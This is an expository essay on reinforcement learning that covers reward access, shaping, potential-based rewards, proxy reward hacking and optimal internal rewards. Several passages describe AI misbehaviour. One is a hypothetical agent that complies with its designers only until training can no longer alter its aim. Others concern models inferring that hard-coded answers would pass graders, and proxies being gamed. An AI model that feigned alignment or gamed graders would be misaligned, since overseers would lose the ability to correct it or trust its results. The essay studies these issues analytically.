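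Hubinger and colleagues discuss a design of this sort, which combines a hand-built search with a model trained to predict the training signal. Training favours accurate predictions, even when an inaccurate one would have produced good behaviour. This avoids some of the ways a learned aim can drift from the signal. But many models fit the training data equally well and disagree about unfamiliar situations, so the search could still go wrong there.

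How much access a system has to reward can depend on what counts as part of the system. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to each question and a separate reward model picks the best. The combined system uses an estimate of reward for every question, but the language model inside it does not.

The most direct kind of access is to receive the reward as an input. A *recurrent network* has internal numbers, its activations, that change with each input, so it can remember things while its parameters stay fixed. The network in *RL²* (2016) receives past rewards along with its observations and past actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained its parameters slowly, over many tasks. Afterwards the network could learn a new task through its activations alone, and on small problems it performed nearly as well as algorithms that people had designed and proved optimal. *Where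 Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) uses a similar network and keeps its parameters fixed during evaluation, so any learning must happen in the activations.

A much simpler rule shows what a reward input can do. One of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The rule is to pull the same lever again if the reward input reads 1, and otherwise to switch. If somebody swaps the levers, the rule gets 0 once and then switches to the lever that now gives 1, while a frozen policy that had learned to pull the left lever would keep pulling it. If somebody cuts the reward input so that it always reads 0, the rule switches levers at every pull and pulls the rewarded lever half the time. If the input sticks at 1 instead, the rule stays with whichever lever it pulled last.

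A language model can have access to its reward without receiving it as an input. Its training text includes descriptions of graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning, and its prompt may describe how somebody will judge the answer. A model that writes code can often run some tests itself, and if the grader uses the same tests, their output predicts the reward almost perfectly. The model might infer from such sources that a program with stored answers would pass. This inference can be wrong or become outdated. The model has no way to respond if developers replace the grader without telling it, but its behaviour may change if they tell it that they have replaced the grader, even if they haven't. Some experiments on what models pursue depend on changing such beliefs.

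In the following table, the parameters stay fixed after training unless an entry mentions further updates or new rewards.

| Learner | Route from the signal to its choices | What the system could do with it | If somebody cuts or alters the signal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved lookup table | None while it acts | Nothing | Same behaviour |
| Policy-gradient network | Past updates only | Repeat what earned reward in training | Same behaviour until updates resume |
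| Q-learning | Stored estimates of return | Rank the available actions | Same behaviour until new rewards revise the estimates |
| Actor-critic | The critic's estimates, through the actor's past updates | Learn from steps that earn nothing at the time | Same behaviour, even without a separate critic |
| Planner with a reward model | Predictions that it consults before acting | Find new ways to earn predicted reward | Same behaviour if only the real signal changes; an immediate change if somebody edits the model |
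| Recurrent policy with past rewards as input | The reward itself, after each action | Adapt to a new task with the same parameters | Behaviour can change within a few steps |
| Language model that has read about graders | Training text, the prompt and test results | Infer what a grader will accept | Same behaviour unless news of the change reaches the model |

### Access and aim

Access by any of these routes doesn't show what a system is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything. The two-action policy earns reward without representing it. A system can also predict reward without wanting it or doing anything to obtain it. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a simple linear formula that uses a numerical representation of a prompt to predict the average reward a language model's answers will get from a reward model. Its predictions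 account for a substantial part of the variation in reward across new prompts.

A language model may contain such estimates even if nobody built a part to make them. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a separate small network to predict, from the numbers inside a language model, whether the model would answer a question correctly. The small network's predictions were moderately accurate before the model began its answer, and it needed fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer. Xu and colleagues then set the most useful 1% to zero, one layer at a time, in a Qwen model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, compared with an average of 74.6% when they set a random 1% to zero. In the layer where they also tested factual recall, the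 recall scores changed by less than four percentage points.

This suggests that the model uses something in those numbers when it reasons. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of the numbers they erased tend to be very large, and erasing large numbers could do damage for unrelated reasons. The numbers may also have little to do with reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward equals the chance of being right, so a model that tracks whether its argument is working would look the same as one that tracks its likely reward. Telling them apart would require a grader that sometimes rewards wrong answers.

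A system could even know exactly what earns reward, earn it, and aim at something else. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a small grid that runs for five episodes. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but it aims to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the agent only after the first and second episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its aim to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its aim alone, and it can go to B in the remaining three. So the agent best achieves its own aim by behaving as its designers want until they can no longer change it.

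Hubinger and colleagues use this case to distinguish two ways in which the training signal can enter a system. Updates may build the signal into the system's aims, or the system may learn about the signal as a fact about the world, possibly through its inputs. The second way gives the system access to the signal, but we cannot infer its aim from that access. An agent that knows the rule for getting reward might aim for the reward itself, aim for something else that reward helps it get, or have no use for the knowledge.

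A system that can infer things could aim at reward without ever having access to it. People aim at outcomes they have never experienced, and a language model that has read about graders could in principle do the same. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* correctly observes that the model never sees the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it wrongly concludes from this that the model will not learn the goal of getting more reward. Whether trained models do come to pursue reward is a separate dispute, and *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known statement of the case against.

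If a model did pursue reward, its beliefs about the reward would matter more than the reward itself. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on this. It suggests that if training is going to produce some desire for high scores anyway, developers should try to give that desire a harmless form. The model would want a high score on whatever it believes the current scoring function to be, so developers could satisfy it once it is deployed by promising the maximum score as long as it did nothing dangerous. The model must believe this promise, so the proposal includes training it to trust what developers say about scoring.

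### The objection that an update is a form of access

One could reasonably object that this definition of access is too narrow. Thousands of updates leave a lot of information about the reward in a network's parameters, and anyone who watched a trained robot collect cans and avoid walls could guess most of the scoring rules. On this view, if information in a prompt counts as access, information in the parameters should too.

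Williams's description of learning gives the objection some support. In his account, the environment evaluates the network's output, then every unit in the network receives the reward and adjusts its own weights. Each unit is "itself a learning agent", so the agent certainly receives the reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* defines the agent more narrowly, as the network without its update rule. It compares reinforcement learning to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit on command, without ever giving any dog a biscuit.

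The breeding comparison also leaves out that training changes the model itself. A comment on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* warns against thinking of gradient descent as simply picking a good model from the space of possible ones, because each small change builds on the earlier ones. One can add that a breeder does not alter any dog, whereas a policy-gradient update changes the parameters that set the probability of the rewarded action. In that respect, a dog that learns from biscuits is a better comparison than a line of dogs selected by a breeder.

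The two sides need not disagree about what happens in the computer or in any experiment, but they will use the word "access" for different purposes. If past updates count as access, then past selection should too, since Robby's table also carries information about the scoring rules. Robby and the planner would then both have access, and the word would no longer distinguish them in the way that matters when somebody edits the planner's reward model and the planner changes course at the next step. Updates also leave information about which actions to take, which can be much less than information about the reward. In the two-action policy, for example, rewarding one action produced the same parameters as penalising the other.

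The wider meaning of access is more useful for a system that keeps learning while in use. Suppose a company updates its model every night on the day's ratings from users. If the ratings stop at noon, the model will behave the same way all afternoon, because it has no access to them in the narrow sense. But over several months the ratings would change its behaviour considerably, so predicting its behaviour next year requires treating the model and its nightly updates as one system, which does receive the ratings.

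## Reward shaping and when it changes what is learned

Reward can strengthen an action only if the learner sometimes performs it. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a distant goal and nothing otherwise. If its early, mostly random movements never take it there, it never receives a reward to learn from. Designers often deal with this by adding a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for behaviour that seems to lead towards the goal. The term comes from animal training.

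### Successive approximations

The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot on the wall of a box. A trainer who waited for the first peck might wait hours, days or weeks. Skinner instead gave the hungry bird food when it turned slightly towards the spot. Once it did this often, he withheld the food until it also moved towards the spot, then until it came closer, then until it put its head forward, and finally until its beak touched the spot. This usually took two or three minutes. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines shaping as "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". Reinforcement is a consequence, such as food, that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. It is differential when only some versions of the behaviour earn it.

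Skinner never showed the pigeon the behaviour he wanted, and his target affected the bird only through the timing of the food. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* explains that, in Skinner's view, the link between response and consequence selects the animal's actions, much as the fitness function selects among Robby's tables. He did not regard the animal as an intelligent agent that selects useful actions itself. Unlike Robby, the pigeon receives its reward and can notice when the food stops.

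Keller and Marian Breland made a business of training animals in this way. When they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television, and had run into a puzzling pattern of failures. One raccoon had to put coins in a metal box to earn food. It managed this with one coin, though it was reluctant to let go, but with two it spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse although it earned no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five per portion of food. After weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. Making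 the animals hungrier strengthened the habit.

Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift", because the animals drifted towards what their species does with food in nature. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process was closer to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal starts to respond to a signal for food as it would to food itself. Breland and Breland chose their cases more or less at random from many failures and ran no controlled comparison, so we can't tell from these cases how common drift is. They do report that about a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a toy capsule off a slide instead dragged capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

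Drift is almost the reverse of specification gaming, because the pig gave up a way of earning food that worked instead of finding an unintended one. On either explanation, a trained animal's behaviour depends on its existing tendencies as well as the reinforcement rule.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Skinner no longer fed his pigeon for half a turn by the time it was pecking the spot, but a machine's shaping reward often stays in place throughout training. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that constantly adjusting rewards may be practical with a pet but is less obviously so with a robot. If the reward for partial progress never stops, the learner can keep collecting it without ever finishing the task.

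Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a paper of the same name, quotes their report that the system rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward while approaching the goal on one side of the circle and lost none while riding away on the other. Such circles are also very stable on a bicycle.

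A soccer robot can go wrong in the same way. Goals are rare at first, so a designer might add a reward for getting the ball. In Parr's account, the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the robot may even learn to break contact so that it can make contact again.

One remedy is to keep the extra rewards small. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05 and a goal a weight of 1,000. A robot moving towards the ball at half a metre per second would earn 0.025 per step, so it would need 40,000 such steps to match the reward for one goal. Another is to switch rewards on and off. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) rewards each skill only while the robot is supposed to be using it, because a reward for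 speeding up the ball in a kick would conflict with one for slowing it down in a trap.

*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not use a distant goal. Its robot gets up to 3 points for matching a commanded speed, up to 1.5 for matching a commanded rate of turn, and 2 for continuing to ride, among other terms. It therefore earns fewer points at every step if it rides in circles when commanded to go straight. These choices are sensible but involve a lot of judgement, and none guarantees that the best behaviour under the combined reward is also the best under the original one.

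### Paying for a change in potential

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping reward that is guaranteed not to change which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. The learner gains reward for moving to a situation with higher potential and loses reward for moving to one with lower potential.

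Suppose a robot circles near its goal, so that its distance from the goal goes 3, 2, 1, 2, 3. One scheme gives it 1 point for each step closer and nothing for a step away. The other defines the potential as minus the distance and gives the robot the change in potential at each step.

| Move | Approach bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 |
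| From 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole circuit | 2 | 0 |

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Under the first scheme, going straight there earns 3 + 10 = 13 points, while seven circuits earn 14, so with enough time the robot earns more by circling and never reaching the goal. Under the second scheme, the robot gains nothing by circling, however long it continues.

The general form includes the discount γ on later rewards. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

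F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that if we add F to the original reward, every policy that was optimal before is optimal afterwards, and the other way round. To prove this, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), and the third takes that away. Everything in between cancels, like the sections of a folding telescope, and leaves

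γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a final situation with potential 0, the first term is 0. If the episode goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) depends only on where the robot started, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

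With discounting, a single circuit no longer earns exactly 0. If γ is 0.9, the four moves above earn 1.2, 1.1, −0.8 and −0.7, or about 1.03 in total once the later ones are discounted. The robot still has no reason to circle, because its discounted shaping reward would total 3 points whether it circled forever or went straight to the goal, so only the original reward distinguishes the two.

The proof covers poor policies as well as optimal ones. As Klassen notes, this means a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original. The designer can choose any potential, even an unhelpful one, so infinitely many rewards share the same optimal policies.

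### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other transformation of the rewards may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment, except for multiplying them all by a positive number, which doesn't change how policies rank. Parr explains that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy.

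Some bonuses that are not potential-based are also harmless. In a simplified bicycle task on Klassen's slides, each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 points for each step in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back still loses 1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1 point, so circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus were only 1 point, a step forward would be worth 0 and each trip forward and back would lose a point, so the best plan would still be to ride straight to the goal. The same 1-point bonus was harmful in the earlier loop because steps there had no penalty. A designer who knows the step penalty can check whether a bonus is safe, but a potential-based bonus is safe without this check.

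Small departures from the form can matter. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount and give a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though later rewards are discounted. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step. With γ at 0.99, the addition is only a hundredth of the potential, but a robot that stays in one place forever receives it at every step, and the discounted total equals the whole potential.

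Cutting episodes short causes another problem. Robby's episode ends after 100 actions wherever he is standing. If his potential were minus the distance to the nearest can, a table that left him one square from a can would score 2 points more than one that left him three squares away, even if both had collected the same number of cans. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 at the last step.

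### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares finished policies and does not predict which policy a learner will have found when training stops. Shaping is useful because it can change which policy that is. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that well-chosen potentials can substantially reduce learning time. In one of its experiments, a robot had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps still needed, calculated as the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. In a ten-by-ten grid, the starting corner is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential would be −18/0.8 = −22.5.

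The ideal potential would be the expected return of an optimal policy from each situation. The best action would then have a shaped value of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the learner could tell them apart without looking further ahead. Nobody knows these values before training, but an actor-critic system estimates them as it learns. The number it trains on, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the original reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with the critic's estimate V as the potential. The 3 points that strengthened Robby's habit of leaving a can behind were a shaping reward of this kind. Parr warns that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration on the wrong places, although the optimal policy stays the same.

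A neural network of limited size can't represent every policy, but this alone doesn't invalidate the theorem. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy's return, so the best policy the network can represent stays the same. Since Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the network's parameters, the exact gradient of the average return doesn't change. In a policy-gradient method that credits each action with the rewards after it, the potential acts as a baseline that depends on the state.

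But real training takes a limited number of noisy steps, and different noise can lead a network to a different policy. Two policies may earn the same reward in training and behave differently elsewhere, like the agents that learned to reach doors or red objects. Shaping could affect which of them training produces without violating the theorem. A designer who wants good results after a fixed amount of training might even search for a reward that changes the ranking of policies, because the learner may never find the optimal one.

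### A different reward or a different starting point

We know exactly what potential-based shaping does in Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q of the return from each action in each situation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for situation s. If Q denotes the first learner's estimates and Q′ the second's, then Q′ = Q + Φ at the start.

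Both learners now go through the same experience. They take action a in situation s, receive the original reward r and arrive in s′. Each then changes its estimate for that action by a fraction of its prediction error. The shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′) is the highest estimate for any action in s′. The other learner's error is

r + γ max Q′(s′) − Q′(s, a)

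Substituting Q + Φ for Q′ gives

r + γ max Q(s′) + γΦ(s′) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

which is the same error with the terms in a different order. Both learners therefore change their estimate by the same amount, and Q′ is still Q + Φ afterwards. The argument applies again to the next experience, and to every one after that.

For example, suppose there is no discount, both learners correct their estimates by half the error, and both take a step from distance 3 to distance 2 that earns no original reward. The shaped learner's estimates all start at 0. It receives 1 point for the step, so its error is 1 and its estimate for the step rises to 0.5. The other learner's estimates start at −3 for every action at distance 3 and −2 for every action at distance 2. Its error is −2 − (−3) = 1, so its estimate for the step rises from −3 to −2.5. Both learners' estimates for this step are now half a point higher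 than their estimates for the other actions at distance 3.

Most rules for choosing between actions depend only on such differences, including always taking the action with the highest Q and the usual ways of adding random exploration. Given the same experiences, the two learners therefore have the same probabilities for their next action, and an observer could not tell from a learner's behaviour whether the designer had given it a different reward or a better starting point. The stored numbers do differ, since one table predicts shaped return and the other original return, but this doesn't affect which actions the learners choose.

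Inferring a system's aim from the reward in its training program is therefore risky. In this case, a shaping reward that looks like an instruction to value progress towards the goal has the same effect as an initial guess about which situations are promising. Further experience can correct that guess. A Q-learner's starting values normally lose their influence with more training, whereas the pigs' existing tendency to root became stronger.

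Wiewiora concluded that when the learner's values fit in a table of manageable size, designers should just set the starting values and leave the reward alone. Choosing all the starting values is less simple with a neural network, so a shaping reward may still be more convenient there. Because a potential has the same effect as a set of starting values, it can also do harm. If the starting values are too low, the time a learner takes to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In an environment without randomness, starting values that are too high avoid this, because the learner lowers its estimate of each action that disappoints, which makes the untried ones look better.

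### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A shaping reward supplements the original one, but often the designer has no reward that captures the real objective and has to train on a proxy alone. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy's score on the proxy could never lower its score on the true reward. They call the two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Two rewards can be unhackable even if one treats two policies as equal where the other prefers one of them.

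Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. One set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy only if it contains more of the two rewarded rooms, so its true value is at least as high even if only the other set includes the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

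The same can happen if the proxy covers every room but ignores how much each one matters. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point per room, while the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The proxy never reverses the true order of two policies, because even the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, more than the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

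Each of these policies either always cleans a given room or never does. Once policies can involve chance, even the proxy that omitted only the kitchen can rank two policies in the wrong order. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else gets 0.5 from the proxy, and its true value is also 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time gets only 0.4 from the proxy, but its true value is 1.4.

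Skalse and colleagues proved that this is typical. If we allow all policies that involve chance, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The argument is easiest if a policy may choose at random, at the start of an episode, which of two other policies to follow. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best policy and the worst, and consider mixtures of these two. Under each reward, any other policy has the same value as some mixture. Suppose one policy matches a mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time under the true reward, but 40% of the time under the proxy. The mixture that follows the best policy 50% of the time is then worse than this policy by the true reward and better by the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means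 that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward. Potential-based shaping is an example of the other case, in which both rewards rank all policies the same way, because it subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy's value. A designer can therefore change the reward safely in this way, but a proxy that leaves something out will rank some policies wrongly. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. With a finite set of policies, there are always some useful unhackable pairs of rewards, as with the robot that never acts at random.

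Skalse and colleagues say this standard may be too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable if there is a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, even if training would never find it. For example, a policy that solves climate change could have a high true value and a low dishwashing score, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it. A hackable proxy will also not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some such experiments, the true reward first rises with the proxy and then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so good early results do not show that a proxy is safe to optimise further.

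A later definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes from Laidlaw and colleagues, is less strict. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before this stage of training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The 2025 paper uses this definition to prove that its repaired rewards are not hackable.

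The two definitions can disagree about the cleaning robot. With true values of 1, 1.5 and 3 and a proxy of 1 point per room, a robot that maximises the proxy cleans the whole house. No reference policy could do better, so the proxy's wrong ranking of the other policies does no harm. But if the robot only has time to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it will choose the attic and bedroom. Their true value is 2.5, so it does worse than a reference policy that cleans the kitchen, which is worth 3.

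### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Training a language model on mathematics problems can raise the difficulty that shaping was meant to solve. The grader scores only the final answer, and on a hard problem all 16 attempts may be wrong. Developers can add rewards for intermediate steps, and the results above show which problems to watch for when they do.

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 0.1 for each reasoning step it judges valid, and a correct final answer gets 1. A correct solution with four valid steps gets 1.4, while a wrong one with 15 valid but pointless steps gets 1.5. The reward has the same flaw as the one in the bicycle example, because the model can get more reward by adding steps than by reaching the correct answer.

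Now suppose the developers use a potential. Before each step, a separate program estimates the chance that the solution will end up correct, and the model is rewarded by the change in this estimate. Say the estimate starts at 0.25, rises to 0.6 after a good first step and falls to 0.1 after a mistake, and the final answer is wrong. The potential is set to 0 at the end, so the step rewards are 0.35, −0.5 and −0.1, which add up to −0.25. A correct solution to the same problem also gets −0.25 from its steps, however long it is, plus 1 for the answer, for a total of 0.75. Padding therefore adds nothing to the total reward, even if the estimates are poor.

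If the developers add up these rewards for each answer and train with GRPO, the shaping has no effect. It shifts every answer's total by the same −0.25, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. Summed step rewards affect GRPO training only if their total varies between answers to the same question, and then they may also change which answers are best.

Potential-based rewards are useful here only if they are assigned to individual steps. If each step of the wrong solution gets credit only for the change in potential it causes, the good first step gets 0.35 and the mistake gets −0.5, instead of both getting the same negative credit. The best policy stays the same, but the training signal contains more information about where the answer went wrong.

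Developers also use the term "reward shaping" for changes meant to alter the ranking of policies. When a reward model trained on human preferences grades the answers, very high scores may come from its errors rather than from very good answers. Suppose one policy always scores 4 and another scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the developers cap the score at 6, its average falls to 3 and training favours the first. Fu and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods and concluded that the reward should have an upper bound, rising quickly at first and then levelling off slowly. Their own method resisted reward hacking even after long training. The potential-based theorem does not justify such a cap, which helps only if the developers are right that the highest scores are the least trustworthy.

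## Why the best internal reward can differ from the designer's objective

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee is of little use to a learner that will never find the best policy. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) dropped the guarantee and looked for the reward that makes a particular learner do best by the designer's standard, even if that reward describes a different task.

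The idea comes from biology. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but no animal receives a running count of its descendants to learn from. Animals learn from pleasure, pain, hunger and thirst, which their own brains produce. In this sense an animal's reward is internal, and it can differ from what natural selection favours.

### A search for rewards around a search for behaviour

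Singh and colleagues call the result of this search the *optimal reward function*. In the notation of their 2010 paper, slightly simplified, it is

r* = argmax_r E_M E_h [F(h)]

r is a candidate reward function, and M is an environment drawn at random from those the learner might face. The history h records everything that happens as the learner learns from r over its life in M. The fitness function F gives the whole history one score. The two E's average this score over environments and over the chance events within a life, and argmax picks the r with the highest average.

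Finding the best internal reward takes two loops. In the inner loop, a new learner starts in one environment and updates its behaviour using a candidate reward, r. It never receives the designer's objective, F. At the end of the learner's lifetime, the outer loop scores its history with F. The outer loop repeats this process in other environments, averages the scores, and then does the same for the next candidate reward. Suppose F counts meals eaten. Learners that get 1 point per meal eat 40 meals in one environment and 60 in another, while learners that also lose 0.1 points for every thirsty step eat 70 and 50. The averages are 50 and 60 meals, so the outer loop chooses the second reward. The number of points the learners collected doesn't affect this choice, and the total under the second reward could even be negative.

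The candidates include *fitness-based* rewards, which give one value to events that add to fitness and another to everything else. The optimal reward is by definition the best candidate, so it cannot do worse than these. We can learn only by experiment how much better it does and what it looks like.

### A penalty for thirst

The first experiment uses a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms with gaps in the walls. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change between lives. The agent can move, eat or drink. It gains one unit of fitness for each time step it is not hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

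Singh and colleagues used a Q-learner that ran for 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For every reward function, they tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result.

Many of these rewards produced more eating than the best fitness-based reward, and every one that did penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 for a step when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for a step when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Fitness peaked sharply at this value. With larger penalties, some agents avoided thirst much more successfully but ate too rarely. Under the best reward, a meal without thirst earned 0.5, which is 0.51 more than a hungry step without thirst. This difference is about 13 times the thirst penalty, so the agent still had good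 reason to leave the water.

The penalty probably helps because it gives immediate credit for drinking. Under a fitness-based reward, the agent has to discover that drinking allows it to eat later, and Q-learning passes this information back from the meal one step at a time. The agent must learn this again in every life because the food and water have moved. The reward function can supply the fact that water is useful, which holds in every environment, leaving the agent to learn where the water is.

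Even the reward for ordinary hungry steps matters. The worst of the three classes of reward gave a positive value for not being hungry and exactly 0 otherwise. The agent's estimates start near 0. If ordinary steps earn a small negative reward, these estimates are too high, which encourages exploration. A reward of 0, which a designer might well consider neutral, does not have this effect.

Exhaustive search is practical only for small sets of rewards. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs, to write reward functions for the same task. These reward functions outperformed the best one from the exhaustive search, partly because they were not restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding two or four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

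### Opening boxes before they contain food

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow argued that monkeys must have a drive to manipulate objects, because they would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Rats will also cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues wanted to see whether something like this drive could emerge when a search over possible rewards scored agents only on eating.

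This experiment used the same grid, with boxes in two of the corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent can eat the food only during that step, because the food then escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could directly increase its fitness.

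They tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version differed from the best fitness-based reward in only two places:

| Agent's situation | Best fitness-based reward | Best reward overall |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Under the fitness-based reward, the agent receives −0.01 at every step in the first half of life, whatever it does. Under the best reward, opening a box raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step. This difference was enough to make the agent practise opening boxes. By the time food appeared, it knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

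The best reward also changed how agents fed. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes less time. Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one.

In the first half of such a life, the agent would appear to open empty boxes for no benefit. This would look like play, and Singh and colleagues argue that no sharp line separates this kind of motivation from the motivation to eat. Both come from the same reward function but differ in how directly the behaviour leads to fitness. A potential-based reward for opening boxes would have been less useful here, because the agent could unlearn its effect during the 10,000 steps without food.

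### Limits of time, information and planning

In both experiments the agents had too little time. The Q-learner would have found good behaviour under a fitness-based reward too if it had lived long enough in an environment that stayed the same. In another experiment, the agent was missing information, so more time would not have solved the problem.

A simulated bird lives on a grid of three corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the end of one corridor. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the same square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it at every step, but the model uses only what the bird can currently observe. It has no record of which corridors the bird has just checked, and it predicts food in places where the bird has found food before.

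Singh and colleagues let the reward include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. If the bird last took a given action on its current square c steps ago, the bonus for taking it again is 1 − 1/c, which is 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. The search chose the weights for this bonus and for eating.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
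| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

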